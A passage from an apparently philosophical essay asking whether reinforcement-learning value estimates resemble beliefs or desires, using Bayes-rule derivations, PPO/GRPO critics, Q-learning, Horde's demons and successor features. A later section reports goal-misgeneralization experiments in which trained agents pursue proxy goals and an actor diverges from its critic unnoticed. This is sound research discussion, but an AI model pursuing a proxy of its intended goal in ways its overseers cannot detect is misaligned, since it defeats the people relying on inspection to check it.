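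Wang and colleagues prove that this probability changes from token to token by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write V<sub>t</sub> for the true probability of success before token a<sub>t</sub>, and R for the final reward. The probability after the token is

$$V_{t+1} = \Pr(R{=}1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \frac{V_t \,\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R{=}1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

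and the probability of failure after the token is

$$1 - V_{t+1} = \frac{(1 - V_t)\,\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R{=}0)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the common denominator and leaves the odds of success, the ratio of success to failure:

$$\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} = \frac{V_t}{1-V_t}\cdot\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R{=}1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R{=}0)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, changes by the logarithm of the last ratio, which is the token's probability in solutions that succeed divided by its probability in solutions that fail. The proof assumes that the policy stays fixed, that success is neither certain nor impossible beforehand, and that the token can occur in both kinds of solution.

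Suppose the model has an even chance of success, and then writes a token that occurs next in 10 percent of the continuations that succeed and 40 percent of those that fail. Out of 200 continuations, 100 would succeed and 100 would fail, and the token would occur in 10 of the successes and 40 of the failures. The probability of success therefore falls from 0.5 to 10/50, or 0.2, and the odds fall from 1 to 0.25. If the token after that is three times as common in successes as in failures, the odds rise to 0.75 and the probability to about 0.43.

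*OPPO* (2026) gives the same rule and adds that one token can move the probability by at most a quarter of the size of the change in log-odds. In the example, the log-odds fall by 1.39, so the probability can fall by at most 0.35, and it falls by 0.3. The two likelihoods in the ratio can't be observed directly, because nobody knows while the model is writing which solutions will succeed. *OPPO* proposes substitutes for the ratio that don't require a learned value estimate. Wang and colleagues instead train a network that outputs a change in log-odds at each token, add up the changes, and fit the resulting probabilities to the final outcomes.

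This result is easy to overrate, because it holds for any probability that someone conditions on more and more information, whether the probability concerns a proof, an election or the weather. It also applies only to the true values, and Wang and colleagues say that nothing guarantees that their network's outputs match the true likelihood ratios. The result does supply a standard of correctness, the same one that philosophers usually apply to degrees of belief. A value estimate is mistaken if it doesn't fall when the model writes something typical of failed solutions. Desires don't have to meet a similar standard. For example, Nora's desire for tea isn't mistaken if it stays just as strong when she learns that the kettle is probably broken.

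The true value of a partial solution can change abruptly from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues estimated these values by having a model finish each partial solution many times and counting how often it succeeded. In one solution, the model correctly wrote that sin²x = 0 when a = 0, then claimed that the only solution was x = 0. The estimated probability of success fell by 0.992 over that step. In another problem, the correct step "Choose 2 of the remaining 4" raised it by 0.430.

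These values measure the chance of eventual success, not whether the latest step is correct. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this difference to explain cases where a learned estimate failed to fall at the step where a model made an error. The explanation is only partly convincing. If a model often notices and repairs its errors, making one may barely lower its chance of success, so the estimate should stay high. But when the error does ruin the solution, as in the trigonometry example, an accurate estimate would fall at that step.

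In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), the value estimate is a language model's judgement. The language model receives a partial solution, along with the information that the model being judged solves 29 percent of such problems on average, and has to analyse how likely this attempt is to succeed. It is instructed to assess that particular model's chances, not whether the problem is solvable, so the prompt makes the estimate's dependence on the policy explicit.

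This kind of tracking doesn't require further learning. An estimator with fixed weights can still give a lower estimate after a bad step, because the step changes its input. But it can't learn from how the solution turns out. If its estimates for geometry problems are too high, they will be just as inflated after a hundred failed geometry problems. People revise their beliefs both by noticing new facts about the current case and by learning from how earlier cases ended.

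### Critics that train a policy

A value estimate is often most like a belief in systems where it has the least to do with action. In *actor-critic* training, a network called the actor chooses actions, and another called the critic estimates their value. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the usual arrangement in robotics, where the critic's TD error is used as feedback to improve the actor. Training makes an action more likely in similar states if it turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely if it turns out worse.

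The important quantity is the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average in the same state:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = q_\pi(s,a) - v_\pi(s)$$

For a language model with a single reward at the end, a token's advantage is the amount by which it changes the probability of success. The token in the earlier example lowered that probability from 0.5 to 0.2, so its advantage is −0.3. Suppose the solution containing it still ended with the right answer. There are then two obvious ways to estimate the advantage. One is to subtract the critic's estimate before the token from its estimate after, which gives −0.3 and makes the token less likely. The other is to subtract the critic's estimate before the token from the actual outcome, which gives 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 and makes the token more likely. The two methods agree on average, because the model succeeds one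 time in five after this token, and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.3. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training method that keeps each change to the policy small, can use either estimate or a mixture of the two, controlled by a number λ much like Sutton's.

The choice determines how much the critic's errors matter. When training uses the actual outcome minus the critic's estimate, the estimate has no effect on the average direction of learning. The size of each update is the advantage times ∇ log π(a|s), the change in the weights that would make the chosen action more likely. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the part that comes from the critic is

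$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\,V(s) = V(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Even an absurd critic would teach the same lessons on average. A good critic makes the lessons less noisy, much as a teacher learns more from a test score after allowing for how hard the test was. In practice noise matters a great deal, and PPO's limits on each update mean that the cancellation isn't exact. Wang and colleagues raised average scores in mathematics by 7.0 and 8.4 points in two language models by changing how the critic represented its estimates. When training relies on differences between the critic's estimates instead, its errors can push the policy in the wrong direction even on average.

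Some training methods have no learned critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This average replaces the critic's predictions, so GRPO doesn't need to estimate how a half-written solution will turn out. However, every token in an answer gets the same credit, which is less precise than the credit an accurate critic could assign.

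In the simplest form of actor-critic training, the same TD error changes both the critic's estimate and the actor's behaviour. This doesn't give the critic's estimate both directions of fit, because the actor doesn't change in order to make the prediction come true. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating off when the room reaches 22, whereas an actor that gets a return of 22 where the critic predicted 20 becomes more likely to do the same thing again. Training pushes the actor to exceed the critic's estimate by as much as it can, and the estimate is then raised towards the higher returns.

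After training, the critic no longer affects a language model's behaviour, except through what the policy has already learned from it. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) reports that most researchers and engineers who train language models with PPO deploy only the policy, and that they often don't save or release the critic. Altering the critic's estimates or deleting it at that point wouldn't change what the language model writes, though this doesn't hold for any layers the critic shares with the policy. During training, the critic passes the steering test indirectly, by shaping what the policy learns, but it fails the test afterwards. A besire should move its owner to act while she has it, and a deployed language model no longer has its critic.

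### Action values that choose the action

Action values can affect behaviour much more directly. The method known as *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state and updates it after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Apart from occasional random trials, the system takes the action with the highest estimated return. It has no separate policy, so without the estimates it would have to act at random or stop.

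Because its update takes a maximum over actions, Q-learning's estimates approach the return that would follow if the system took action a now and the best available action at every later step. That return depends on the environment, the reward and the discount, but not on how the system currently behaves. The system's behaviour only determines which actions it gets evidence about. In this respect Q-learning's estimates are closer to ordinary forecasts than a critic's are, although they steer the system far more directly. The maximum also biases the estimates upward. If ten actions are all worth 0 and their estimates are scattered around 0 by chance, the highest estimate will be above 0, and the update will treat it as the state's value.

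Suppose the system in the corridor can either go on or turn back when it is in B. The correct action values in B are 0.9 for going on and 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for turning back, so the system goes on. Now suppose that after training, with learning switched off, someone changes the estimate for turning back to 0.95. The system then turns back to A every time it reaches B and walks forward to B again, so it never reaches the exit or receives another reward.

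If the system were still learning, the damage would last for only one trip. After turning back and arriving in A, the system would compare its estimate of 0.95 with the better-informed figure of 0.729 and, with α at 0.5, lower the estimate to about 0.84. That is less than 0.9, so next time it would go on instead of turning back. In a system deployed with fixed weights, estimates fitted to past evidence still guide its choices, but new evidence can't correct them.

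The system's choice in each state depends only on which action has the highest estimated value. If someone multiplied both of B's action values by 100, or added 5 to each, the estimates would be badly wrong as predictions of return, but the system would still choose to go on. So a system can act well on false estimates, and making an estimate more accurate may not change what the system does.

Deep Q-networks (DQN) apply the method to problems with too many states to list. In DeepMind's best-known version, a neural network received recent images from an Atari video game and produced a value estimate for each possible joystick action, and the program took the action with the highest estimate. Bista presents two techniques that make learning more stable. The program stores past experiences and learns from them repeatedly, and it computes its targets with an older copy of the network so that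 they don't shift with every update. With or without these techniques, the trained program chooses actions from its estimates in the same way. Changing the network's weights after training could alter the estimates for thousands of screens at once, and the program would choose differently wherever a different action now had the highest estimate.

### Value networks inside a search

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used value estimates in a third way, to guide a search through possible continuations of the game. When the search reached a new position, a value network estimated who was likely to win from there, and the program combined this estimate with the result of a fast simulated game played from the same position. It added the combined figure to a running average for each move that led there, and these averages helped determine where to search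 next. AlphaZero, its successor, dropped the simulated games and used only the value estimate, or the actual result when a continuation reached the end of the game.

MuZero, a later program, searched without being given the rules of the game. It learned a model that turned the current position and a possible move into an internal description of what would come next, and it estimated value from those descriptions. These estimates can be about situations that never arise, since the program may search a line of play and then reject it. People similarly have beliefs about what would happen if they took actions they then decide against.

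If a trained AlphaZero gave every position the same value estimate, it would still play, with its search mostly following the network's move probabilities. It would still find a checkmate close enough for the search to reach, but it would no longer detect that a natural-looking move led to a lost position twenty moves later. If the sign of the estimate were reversed instead, the search would favour positions that the network rated as lost, and only the move probabilities and the results of finished games reached in the search would counteract this. The estimate directly influences which moves these programs choose, but it is one of several influences, and a long enough search can override it.

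A critic trained for one of these uses can also serve another. *Don't throw away your value model!* proposes keeping the critic from PPO training and using it to guide a search as the language model generates text. The critic compares possible continuations before the model selects one. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses a critic similarly in a text-based game about household tasks. The policy proposes four actions, a learned model predicts the state each would lead to, and the agent takes the action whose predicted state the critic values most.

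A critic used in search is the same network that engineers would otherwise have left on a disk or deleted. It would give the same probability of success for a half-finished task whether or not the search used it, but changing that probability can affect the next action only if the search uses it. This counts against unity on the strict reading, because the predictive role can exist without the motivating one. The looser reading is harder to apply. A critic in a search still depends on a rule that picks the highest value, and an engineer could make that rule pick the lowest without changing any predictions. Q-learning's estimates depend on such a rule too, but they have never had any other connection to behaviour, and no other state in the system ranks the actions.

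## General value functions: the same prediction without a motive

A critic still predicts reward when nothing uses its output. The TD rule that trains it can also train predictions of any other signal a system measures, such as how often a robot's bump sensor will fire or how hot its motors will get. Comparing these predictions with predictions of reward helps show what lets a value estimate influence a system's behavior.

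### Predicting any signal

Three choices define a *general value function*. The *cumulant*, C, is the signal to add up. The *continuation function*, γ(s), replaces the fixed discount rate and sets how much the future beyond each state counts. The *target policy*, π, is the way of behaving that the prediction is about, even if the system is behaving differently at the time. Together they give

$$v_{\pi,\gamma,C}(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,C_{t+1} + \gamma(S_{t+1})\,C_{t+2} + \gamma(S_{t+1})\gamma(S_{t+2})\,C_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s\,]$$

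A general value function is the ordinary value function when its cumulant is reward, its continuation is constant and its target policy is the system's own. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) uses a slightly different form, with a separate term added when the prediction's time span ends, but the cumulant can include that term.

One example is predicting how long a robot has before it hits an obstacle. The cumulant is 1 at every step, and the target policy is to drive straight ahead. The continuation is 1 until the front proximity sensor passes a threshold, and then 0. If the robot would reach that point in three steps, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The robot can learn this prediction even if it sometimes reverses or rests, because the learning method uses the stretches in which its behaviour matches the target policy.

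Sutton and colleagues count a general value function's estimate as true to the extent that it matches what would actually follow. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) describes it as unclear how far such predictions amount to knowledge. A forecast of high sensor readings is certainly less than a belief that there is a wall ahead, but it can be wrong and experience can correct it, which is enough for tracking.

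### Thousands of predictions on one robot

Horde consists of many small learners, which Sutton and colleagues call demons. Each demon learns one general value function from the same stream of experience. The researchers tested Horde on the Critterbot, a three-wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and the state of its own motors. One demon learned how long the robot would take to stop spinning on carpet. It adjusted its estimates when the researchers suspended the robot in the air, and again when they put it on a wooden floor.

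Laptops could run thousands of demons in real time, but *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012) notes that the original work had not tested how well Horde learned at scale. *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) tested this for simpler predictions, those about what would happen under the robot's current behaviour. Psychologists use "nexting" to mean continually predicting what comes next, as people do with the notes of a tune.

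The Critterbot learned 2,160 predictions at once. Of these, 212 were for its 53 sensor readings, each predicted at four time scales (0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds). The other 1,948 were for 487 features that the software computed from the readings, at the same four time scales. The discount rate sets the time scale. At ten steps a second, a discount rate of 0.95 corresponds to about 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 steps, or two seconds.

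Modayil, White and colleagues (2012), in *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time*, report an experiment in which a laptop made and updated 2,160 predictions while a robot circled a small pen with a lamp on one side. Updating them all took 55 milliseconds, within the 100 milliseconds of each step. Every prediction was more accurate than the best constant guess. The eight-second light prediction rose before the light did and fell before the light faded. Most of the learning happened in the first 30 minutes. After three hours and 20 minutes, the error of the light prediction was almost as low as the best fixed weights could have achieved with the same features.

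None of these predictions affected where the robot went. A fixed rule kept it close to the wall, with a random action 5 percent of the time. In the learning algorithm, the predicted signal is usually called "reward", but Modayil and colleagues point out that here it "does not indicate a quantity that the robot wishes to maximize".

### Where the motive comes from

Suppose the can-collecting robot has a network with two outputs for each action, one estimating future bumps and the other future reward. The TD rule trains both on the same experience. As in Q-learning, the robot takes the action with the highest reward estimate, so changing the bump estimates doesn't affect which action it takes. If an engineer connected the selection rule to the bump output instead, the robot would start heading for the furniture, even though its predictions had not changed.

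A Humean will infer that a prediction gets its motivating power from its connection to behaviour, not from what it predicts or how the system learned it. In Horde, for example, eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading, such as the magnetometer reading or the speed of a wheel, while the robot spun back and forth at random for 100,000 steps. During that time their estimates did not affect its movements. When the researchers gave control to the magnetometer demon, the robot turned to the angle with the highest reading and stopped. Under the wheel-speed demon, it kept spinning.

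In another experiment, a demon learned about light while the robot wandered randomly for eight and a half hours. The researchers then faced the robot away from a lamp and gave the demon control, and the robot typically turned at once and drove to the lamp. Sutton and colleagues say that such demons represent how to achieve goals, while those that only predict the results of a given policy hold something more like "declarative facts". But the light demon doesn't make the robot seek light unless it has control. Its estimates are also a kind of fact, about how much light there would be if the robot always did what was best for finding it.

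Opponents of Hume could reply that most of them were talking only about moral beliefs, so a bump prediction that doesn't affect behavior is not a counterexample. They could add that predictions of reward may be special in the same way. That is hard to maintain for these machines, because an unused critic predicts reward without affecting what the machine does, and the light-seeking demon moves a robot that has no other reward. The experiments don't rule out another kind of content that would motivate by itself, but none of these machines has a state that represents anything as right or wrong.

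Bromwich's view raises a different difficulty. If believing something includes being disposed to act as if it were true, a prediction unconnected to any response may not be a belief, and the comparison is no longer between two beliefs. Experiments on *sensory preconditioning* make this reply less attractive. An animal might first learn that a light precedes a tone, when neither matters to it. If the tone later comes before a shock, the animal may also react to the light. Modayil and colleagues describe the animals as making the predictions all along but not expressing them in behaviour until something connects them to a response. Bromwich could say that the disposition was also there all along, but it would be a disposition to react if the tone became frightening, which sounds much like a belief that affects behaviour only when combined with a desire.

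A prediction can also affect behaviour without feeding into the rule that selects actions. If two predictions share layers of a network, learning to predict bumps changes the features available for predicting reward. *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning* (2022) studies a system whose behaviour policy learns to take actions that improve its other predictions. A robot like this might hit the furniture to improve its bump predictions, and stop once they were no longer improving.

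### Predictions with fixed responses

Some predictions produce movement without any reward. In *Pavlovian control*, a robot learns the prediction but its designers fix the response. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest version, in which the robot takes one action when its prediction of an event is above a threshold and another when it isn't. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound that came before food, and on this account learning changed the timing of their response but not the response itself.

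*Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta for Real-World Predictive Knowledge Architectures* (2019) describes how, in 2014, Modayil and Sutton had a robot with few sensors take evasive action when it predicted a collision. This reduced the strain on its motors. Without the prediction, the robot could have reacted only after hitting something. It didn't compare the expected returns of swerving and carrying on, and reward played no part at that moment.

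The collision prediction is a better candidate for a besire than the nexting predictions. It passes the tracking test because experience corrects it, and it steers the robot directly. It also seems to pass the unity test on the looser reading, because one state registers the coming collision and triggers the swerve, and the robot has no goal state that does either job.

*Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control* (2023) connected the same kind of prediction, a prediction of contact, to two different responses. When a robot arm was moving automatically, a prediction above a threshold made it back away slightly and change direction. When a person was controlling the arm, the prediction triggered a warning sound instead, and the person could decide what to do.

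Whether the prediction guides the robot independently of any desire depends on how we interpret the threshold. If an engineer raised the threshold so high that no prediction could reach it, the robot would predict collisions as accurately as before but drive into them anyway. Something separate from the prediction therefore makes the robot avoid collisions, and a Humean may want to call it a built-in desire.

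A fixed response to a prediction doesn't behave like a motive, because it doesn't take into account whether the response helps. Suppose the can-collecting robot has a fixed rule to drive to its dock whenever it predicts a flat battery within ten minutes, and someone locks the door to the room with the dock. The robot will drive to the locked door every time. A robot that learned the value of each action would gradually lower its estimate for going there and try something else. People who want to keep a battery charged also change what they do when they learn that it doesn't work.

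Animals can be similarly inflexible. Lecture slides from Princeton University (2023) describe a conditioned response as "unavoidable, like a reflex, not utilitarian or flexible", and cite a 1986 experiment by Wayne Hershberger. His chicks mostly kept chasing a food cup that moved away at twice their speed when they ran toward it and caught up with them when they ran away.

The robot's swerve is therefore best described as a reflex with a learned trigger. It is weak evidence against Hume because his modern defenders are explaining what people do for reasons, and a reflex such as blinking requires no desire. The prediction that triggers the swerve resembles Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe a situation and direct a response. Its descriptive side meets a stricter standard than the hen's call has to, since false alarms would lower the prediction. Its directive side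 is much cruder than a desire, even though the robot's designers presumably had a desire of their own to protect the motors.

Animal reflexes may involve more than a prediction and a fixed threshold. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) attributes Pavlovian responses in animals to both a learned association and a hard-wired motivational system that reacts immediately to states such as hunger and thirst. If a dog that has just eaten expects food as confidently as before but salivates less, something other than the prediction has changed its response. Hunger is a much more plausible candidate for a desire than a fixed threshold is. Engineers could imitate hunger by lowering a robot's threshold for reacting to a predicted collision when its motors are hot, so that the same prediction would make it move at some times and not at others.

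### Separating predictions from preferences

Some systems separate what they predict from what they favour. The idea goes back to Peter Dayan's 1993 *successor representation*, which describes a state by how often the system will visit each state from there on under its policy, with later visits discounted. In the three-room corridor, the numbers for room A are 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for C. Multiplying each number by the reward for leaving that room (0, 0 and 1) and adding the results gives A the same value as before, 0.81. If the reward moves from C to B, the system can work out that A is now worth 0.9 without walking the corridor again.

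Barreto and colleagues extended the idea from states to features in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of measurable features, r = φ · w, where φ lists the features and w their weights. The action value then splits in the same way:

$$q_\pi(s,a) = \psi_\pi(s,a)\cdot w, \qquad \psi_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,\phi_{t+1} + \gamma\phi_{t+2} + \gamma^2\phi_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\,]$$

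The entries of ψ are the *successor features*, each a general value function with one feature as its cumulant. According to *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* (2022), any TD method can learn them, and they give a policy's action values under any weights.

The can-collecting robot reaches a junction. It predicts a discounted total of 3 cans and 2 encounters with people if it goes left, and 2 cans and no encounters if it goes right. At first, its weights are +1 for a can and −1 for an encounter. Then someone changes the weight for an encounter to +1.

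| | Predicted cans | Predicted encounters | Value when encounters count −1 | Value when encounters count +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Right | 2 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

Before the change, the robot went right. It now goes left, although it predicts the same cans and encounters. This is close to the Humean picture of the mind, which separates beliefs from desires. *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (2019) calls the predictions "reward-independent", and *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) suggests viewing each weight as a "preference" for its feature.

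In principle, a designer can split any value estimate based on reward, because an expected sum of rewards is always a sum over possible events, each weighted by its reward. In practice, the split can take a lot of memory. With 1,000 states, an ordinary value function has 1,000 entries and the successor representation has a million. Chess has far too many positions for either table, so designers have to choose a manageable set of features, and the reward may not be a weighted sum of them. For instance, if a can earns reward only when the robot's bin has room, the system needs a feature for that combination, because separate features for "cans" and "room in the bin" can't express the reward. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) adds that the agent must be able to observe the features during training. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features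 and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some performance guarantees still hold when the features can't express the reward exactly.

Like other value estimates, the predictions also depend on the policy, here the robot's old routine. Once encounters have a positive weight, the best plan might be to wait in the kitchen at lunchtime, which the old routine never does. The robot can partly fix this by storing predictions for several policies and taking the action with the highest predicted value under any of them. If the predictions are exact, this works at least as well as following any one of the stored policies, but it may still be far from the best behaviour for the new weights.

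Designing a system with the split is also different from finding it in a system that learned its values whole. A Q-learning robot trained on the original reward would store only the values 1 and 2 for this junction. A value of 2 could mean two cans and no encounters, or three cans and one encounter, and no one could tell which from the number alone. This robot has no separate weight that someone could flip to make it sociable, and retraining it would change the estimates themselves. A defender of besires can fairly say that these estimates combine what will happen with how much it counts, and that on the looser reading of unity it doesn't matter that a different robot could keep the two apart.

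A value estimate that combines what will happen with how much reward each event brings may still be a plain prediction of reward, just as the total on a shop receipt combines quantities and prices but is still a fact about the bill. When a system keeps the two parts separate, even the weights called "preferences" can be predictions. A designer can set them by hand, but a robot can also fit them to the rewards it receives. If encounters that used to increase reward start to reduce it, this new evidence changes the fitted weight from positive to negative. The fitted weight is an estimate of how much reward an encounter brings, so the only part of the robot's choice that isn't a prediction is the rule that picks the highest total.

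## Do value estimates track return, and does behaviour follow them?

Anyone could work out the true values in the corridor and the office and see whether an estimate was wrong, but nobody can do that for a large network playing a video game or solving a mathematics problem. To check whether such a network's estimates track return, researchers usually run the system many times from the same point and compare the average return with the estimate. To check whether behaviour follows the estimates, they need a situation in which the estimate favours one action and the system might take another.

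### A critic and an actor that disagree

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system on the game with PPO and always put the coin at the far right, beside a wall. When they later put the coin in random places, the character generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels made this behaviour much less common.

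The researchers also compared the critic's average value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. During training, the reward always came beside the wall, so the wall predicted it as well as the coin did. The critic's estimates therefore tracked return in the training levels but stopped doing so when the coin moved.

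To test whether the actor had learned to go wherever the critic's estimate was highest, the researchers made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases in which the character reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. Langosco and colleagues call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because the critic's estimates depended on the wall instead of the coin, and the actor had learned to go right even when that meant passing the wall.

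The disagreement between critic and actor is less surprising given that a critic affects its actor only during training. Moving right was generally rewarded in every level, and the level ended at the coin, so nothing in training distinguished "go right" from "go to the wall". This kind of disagreement can't arise in Q-learning, because the system chooses its actions directly from the estimates.

In CoinRun, the critic rated one place highest and the actor ran past it. A defender of besires therefore can't argue that a trained actor always preserves its critic's estimates in another form, so that the two networks together still amount to one state. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could go wrong in this way even if its critic had learned the true values, in which case an engineer who inspected only the critic would have no warning. The experiment shows that the critic's estimate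 doesn't function as a desire to go right, but it doesn't identify anything inside the actor that does.

Another game in the same work rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The agent may have first wanted keys as a means of opening chests and then come to want them for their own sake, but it would behave the same way if it had learned to pick up keys and sometimes visit chests without ever representing keys as a means to anything.

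### Critics that separate problems better than steps

For a language model solving a mathematics problem, the true value is its chance of success from the current point. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) measured this chance by having the model finish each partial solution 256 times, which gives a standard error of at most about 0.03. It then compared the results with the estimates of an ordinary PPO critic. The main analysis used DeepSeekMath 7B on problems from mathematics competitions.

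In one test, the model wrote five different next steps from the same point. The critic passed if it gave its highest estimate to the step from which the model most often went on to succeed. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time, and for most of training the critic did hardly better. Yet the critic looked well trained by a standard measure, *explained variance* (the share of the variation in outcomes that the estimates account for), which was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the experiments.

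These two results are compatible. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 95 percent of the time and the other half 5 percent of the time. A critic that outputs 0.95 throughout each easy problem and 0.05 throughout each hard one has an explained variance of 0.81, because the variance of the outcomes is 0.25 overall but only 0.0475 within each group. It would still give all five next steps the same estimate, because its estimates depend only on whether the problem is easy or hard.

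In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in a newer model and named it *value flattening*. The model's measured chance of success often jumped or dropped within a solution while the critic's estimate stayed comparatively flat. As training went on, the critic got better at telling successful solutions from failed ones, but its estimates varied less within each solution. The researchers also trained critics on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. With the same training, critics produced smoother and less accurate estimates on larger grids.

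Li and colleagues find part of the explanation in how critics learn. The only reward comes at the end, so every position in a solution has the same target, the final result R. If the critic's estimates over the solution have an average of v̄, its error splits into two parts:

$$\text{average squared error} = (\bar v - R)^2 + \text{variance of the estimates}$$

The second part penalises any variation in the estimates within the solution. Suppose a solution succeeds, so R is 1, and the estimates along the way were 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their average squared error is about 0.187. Estimates of 0.6 at all three positions would have an error of only 0.16, even if the chance of success really was rising.

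This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues show that the true values minimise the expected squared error, so a critic with unlimited data and a flexible enough network would not end up flat. A real critic usually sees one outcome for each solution and has to generalise from it. Li and colleagues identify a second cause. Neighbouring positions differ by a single token, so they push the critic's weights in nearly the same direction. To address this, they train the critic at only three positions, 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through a solution, with one more near the end of long solutions. This reduced the critic's error in predicting rises and falls in value within a solution by 36, 11 and 21 percent at those three positions. The spacing seems to matter too, since training at three random positions produced slightly worse results than ordinary PPO.

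Wang and colleagues tested whether critics at least get the direction of change right. They marked nine points in each solution and had the model complete the solution up to 128 times from each point. They then checked whether the critic's estimate and the measured success rate moved in the same direction between neighbouring points. The ordinary critic was right 50.34 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91 percent at the last. At the step where a false claim ruined the trigonometry solution, the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

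Measurement noise probably explains some of these failures. When the true change is tiny, the measured rate may rise or fall by chance, so even a perfect critic would often seem wrong. But chance alone would pull the score towards 50 percent, not below it. In a separate comparison, the researchers counted only changes larger than one standard error, and ordinary critics still scored about 51 percent.

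*Bringing Value Models Back* reports less discouraging results. An ordinary critic picked the best of four candidate continuations 38.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A generative critic, which is a reasoning language model used as a critic, did so 49.2 percent of the time. Generative critics became reliably more accurate as their size increased from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, but ordinary critics didn't. The paper's explanation is that computing a value may take more steps than a network can perform in one pass.

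Skill at the task isn't enough for accurate value estimates. When GPT-5 was prompted to estimate an 8-billion-parameter model's chances of success, its squared error was more than twice that of a much smaller generative critic trained on that model's results. A critic needs evidence about the particular policy, as we should expect if its estimates are about that policy's return.

Ordinary critics' estimates therefore track differences in return between problems, but track differences between steps only weakly, if at all. How a critic's estimate changes after a particular step is thus poor evidence about whether the step was good. The estimates could still be like beliefs, since many beliefs are just as coarse.

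### How a poor tracker can still help

With the same loss function and a fixed language model, Wang and colleagues' log-odds critic got the direction of change right 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.7 percent for the ordinary design. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap slightly. This improvement in tracking seems far too small to explain the gains of 7.0 and 8.4 points on mathematics benchmarks, mentioned earlier, for models trained with the new critic.

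Much of a critic's usefulness comes from estimating how hard a problem is for the model, which doesn't require judging individual steps. Suppose a model solves a problem nine times in ten. If training subtracts an estimate of 0.9 from the outcome, a success counts as +0.1 and a failure as −0.9, so routine successes change the model little and unexpected failures change it a lot. In this role, the estimate hardly works like a desire, because a higher estimate means that training reinforces the model's actions less.

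GRPO gets the same information from its group averages without a critic, which saves a lot of memory (112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, according to Kazemnejad and colleagues). If ordinary critics mostly measure problem difficulty, PPO and GRPO should perform about equally well, and they have in recent comparisons. The table gives average percentage scores on mathematics benchmarks for models from the Qwen3 family.

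| Experiment | Ordinary critic | No critic (GRPO) | Redesigned or retrained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, 8 billion | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| Li and colleagues, 4 billion | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Li and colleagues, 8 billion | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| *Bringing Value Models Back*, 8 billion | 50.4 | 50.2 | 51.9 |

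The improved critics beat both alternatives every time, but their gains were not proportionate to the improvements in tracking. The generative critic was about ten percentage points better at picking the best continuation, but it raised the final score by only 1.5. The starting point also matters. On what appear to be the same seven benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained with an ordinary critic scored higher than the one Wang and colleagues trained with their improved critic. The two groups used different training problems, and the larger gains may be partly due to ordinary PPO doing unusually badly. The groups also share several members, so their results are not entirely independent.

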